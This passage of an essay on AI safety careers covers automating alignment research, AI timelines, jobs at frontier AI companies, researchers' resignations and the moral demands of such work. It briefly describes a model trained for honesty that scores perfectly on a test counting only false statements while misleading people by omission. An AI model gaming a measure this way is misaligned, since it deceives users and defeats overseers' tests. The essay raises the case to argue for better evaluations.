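| Conceptual research | Working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it | Harder, because no clear signal shows whether a new idea is progress |
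| Direct alignment work | Making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising its training | Partly under way, but it is hard to be confident that the result is safe |

Cotton-Barratt puts the design of tests and benchmarks under conceptual research, although the same people usually do both today. Suppose agents are training a model to be honest, and their test counts only false statements. They could end up with a model that gets a perfect score but misleads people by leaving things out. Someone who noticed the gap and built a test for omissions would improve the agents' later work.

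He therefore sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical research, which AI companies will bring about anyway. He gives more importance to work that complements it, especially specifying better measures. He also suggests ways to help AI with conceptual research, such as collecting good training examples and building benchmarks of conceptual ability. This help carries some risk, because better conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

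Even carefully chosen measures can mislead. Cotton-Barratt thinks developers might turn out to be better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, pushing up the best available score could give a worse result than following their best judgement about training.

He can imagine direct alignment work going much further if an AI that was already fairly well aligned examined each change to itself and accepted those that made it more aligned. But people would need to know that the system was aligned enough to begin with, and they would have to check with each new generation whether the method still worked. By contrast, he thinks that if people could automate conceptual research well, they would have nearly solved the problem, because the same systems could work out how to do the rest safely.

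His division helps the graduate choose a project. If her main strength is running experiments quickly, AI agents may soon do the same work for a few dollars an hour. In his moderate scenario, David Demitri Africa expects that by mid-2027 people will be able to delegate open-ended empirical work to AI, but not a full research cycle. In his aggressive scenario, researchers will be managing mostly or entirely AIs by then. A $100,000 budget would buy 25,000 hours of work from agents like those in Anthropic's experiment, so much of her contribution would come from deciding what they should investigate and whether to believe the results.

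This is awkward for a newcomer, because researchers often develop that judgement by running experiments themselves. She might learn it faster with agents, since she could see the results of 50 ideas in the time it once took to test one. But if she never looks closely at how an experiment went wrong, she may not learn to recognise a misleading result.

### Short, medium and long timelines

How long she should spend learning depends on when AI will transform the world. Todd considers three scenarios:

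| Scenario | What happens | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Short | AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and more general AI follows by about 2030 | Using the skills and position one already has |
| Medium | Bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s | A few years of building skills and connections, then using them |
| Long | Progress stalls, perhaps for several decades | Trying many options and building up expertise |

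Some people argue that everyone should act as if the short scenario were true. The world would be least prepared in that case, and few people would be working on the problem, so each person could make more of a difference. If the assumption turns out to be wrong, people can adjust later.

Todd counters that a student may not even graduate before 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so a young person may do better by betting on having more time. Averaging the two views, he advises people to plan for a date somewhat later than the short scenario. He thinks younger people should lean towards the medium scenario, while established people can concentrate on the short one because they have less to gain from more preparation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* describes this as asking when one's own impact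 will peak instead of when advanced AI will arrive.

The table illustrates the idea with invented figures. Each figure in the last two columns is the person's ability multiplied by the chance that it isn't too late and by how much an extra person still matters at that date.

| When the work takes place | Graduate's ability | Official's ability | Chance it isn't too late | How much an extra person matters | Value of graduate's year | Value of official's year |
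|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| In 2 years | 3 | 11 | 85% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| In 5 years | 8 | 12 | 50% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| In 10 years | 15 | 13 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The official should act now. The graduate's work will be most valuable in two years, so she loses little by training until then. A ten-year training plan would make her very capable, but she would probably finish too late.

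Another argument for starting early is that people's influence may not last. The name 80,000 Hours refers to the length of a typical career, and the interviewer mentioned a joke that Todd's book should be called "8,000 Hours", which is about four years of full-time work. If people will have little influence after four years, a year of preparation would take up a quarter of the graduate's useful career instead of a fortieth. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of leading AI companies that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon".

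A shorter career doesn't by itself make each year more valuable, though. If she would have prevented half a microdoom a year for 40 years, and AI replaces her after four, she prevents 2 microdooms instead of 20. Her early years become more valuable only if decisions once spread over decades are now made in those four years, or if her early work shapes what the automated researchers do later. Both are plausible and favour projects that will be useful soon.

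### Jobs at the leading AI companies

People who agree about the danger of AI disagree about whether to work for companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) concludes that such a job could be the best option for some readers and that some of the roles could be extremely harmful.

The case for joining is that the companies have the most capable models, a great deal of computing power and many of the best potential colleagues. A safety researcher there can study systems that outsiders can't access. The companies can also influence one another. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on how it would handle increasingly dangerous models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones. Employees also gain skills and connections they can use elsewhere. Jade Leung, for example, led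 governance work at OpenAI before moving to a senior post at the UK AI Security Institute.

80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at AI companies, including those in marketing and design, speed up progress towards systems that could cause a catastrophe, which leaves less time to make them safe. Critics of working there add that safety research inside a company can give it an excuse to keep building, and that a junior employee has little hope of steering a business against its commercial interests. They also point out that anyone good enough to be hired by these companies could probably do good research elsewhere.

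Applicants sometimes argue that if they refuse a harmful job, someone else will do it. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak because the person a company chooses is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite accepting much of the case against doing so. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. But he thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic than without it, and that he is unusually well placed to help shape the character of its AI model, Claude. He was unsure the job was the best use of his time, and took it partly as a trial of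 the kind described above, to get "more direct data".

Carlsmith argues that one employee's work can do good even at a company that does harm overall. He accepts that an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so a safety researcher needs a specific reason to think her effect is different. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that a related reason some people have for joining, wanting the most responsible company to win the race, can't be valid for every company at once.

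In September 2026, Jacob Coxon made the opposite decision. He had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he resigned with a public warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Two colleagues who stayed confirmed some of what he said, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Coxon and these colleagues disagreed less about the risk than about what an insider should do about it.

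Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention in the following days, which the companies' chief executives increased by calling for a slowdown. Coxon could not have resigned from Anthropic without first working there, but the graduate would be unwise to take a job there just to resign publicly. Several researchers had resigned with similar warnings in earlier years, and probably few of them reached such a large audience.

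A company job can do more good than harm and still be worse than another option. Suppose a researcher's safety work there would prevent 9 microdooms, but she would also add 3 by making the company more successful, for a net reduction of 6. If she could prevent 7 at an independent group with weaker models, she should go there. A job training more powerful models would do much worse, because no safety work would offset the harm.

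If she does join, she should prepare for the pressures that make it hard to leave. Shares and a high salary can keep people in a job they have come to think is harmful, and colleagues can gradually change how seriously a person takes the risk. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to resign, to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company, and to leave if the job stopped him writing as freely as he wished. Before she starts, the graduate could also write down what would make her leave and ask a friend outside the company to hold her to it.

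### Personal cost and moral demands

Expected value gives little weight to the graduate's own life, since she is one of 8 billion people. She can reasonably give it more.

Wanting to be certain of making a difference is a poor reason to choose a job that does less good on average. A person has better reason to be cautious about her own income and health. An even chance of earning $40,000 or $200,000 a year averages $120,000, but she may sensibly prefer a certain $100,000, because falling to $40,000 would hurt her more than rising to $200,000 would help. Six months' savings or a paid fellowship can make it affordable to try the research without changing her view of it.

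Duties to family are harder to trade away. If she has promised to look after her father, the promise isn't just one more benefit to compare with 10 microdooms. Most people think parents, children and friends have special claims on us, and few would admire someone who abandoned a sick parent for a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

Burnout matters even to someone who cares only about results. A researcher who works 60 hours a week and collapses after three years does less than half as much work as one who works 45 hours a week for ten. If dangerous AI is three years away, the first researcher does a third more work before it arrives, which is why people who expect it soon are tempted to overwork. But tired people make worse decisions, and in research the choice of project can matter more than the number of hours worked.

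Whether morality can require such a career is part of an old dispute about how much people must sacrifice to help others. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He compared failing to give to famine relief with letting a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean. If the graduate's career would save 80,000 lives in expectation, then under Singer's principle she seems obliged to pursue it, even if she would hate the work.

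Bernard Williams objected in 1973 that this kind of reasoning can alienate people from the commitments they build their lives around. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility each person has for their own actions. A safety-minded engineer faces much the same choice when considering a job building more powerful AI because a more reckless person would otherwise get it.

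Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise in 1982. A person may give her own interests extra weight, say 100 times what an impartial observer would, and do less than the most good as long as the loss to others isn't more than 100 times what she would have to sacrifice. This works well for ordinary choices, but it gives the graduate little protection if she accepts the larger estimates, because 80,000 lives outweigh her happiness even at 100 to 1. To keep a right to refuse, she needs a limit on how much one person can be morally required to sacrifice in total, however much is at stake. Many people believe in such a limit. They might say that she ought to give some of her money or time, but not her whole working life.

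### Retreating to private life

Some people who expect a catastrophe want to spend their remaining years with family and friends. The argument for this has some force. If only five good years are left, a person who spends three of them in training gives up most of her remaining life for a tiny chance of changing the outcome, while the pleasures of private life are nearly certain. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February 2026 to write and study poetry, after warning that the "world is in peril".

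One reply is that if everyone who sees the danger stops working on alignment, nobody will be ready if it turns out to be easier than they feared, or if a government suddenly asks for a plan. People can also prepare for such a chance in ways that improve their lives whatever happens, by learning difficult things, building good institutions and making close friends among their colleagues. The forecast may also be wrong, and someone who gives up her career because she expects the world to end in 2031 could reach 2040 with no savings or profession.

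This reply shows that a gloomy forecast is a poor reason for doing nothing, unless she is almost certain that nothing can help, but it doesn't show that she has to take the job. She also has options between taking it and doing nothing. Todd suggests that people who keep their present jobs can donate, explain the risks to others and help build political support for a pause. He says he feels a bit less stressed when he believes he is doing his part.

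If the graduate would rather teach, raise children or write poems, she can say so without first persuading herself that alignment is hopeless. If she keeps her honest estimate of the odds, she can still change her mind when they improve.
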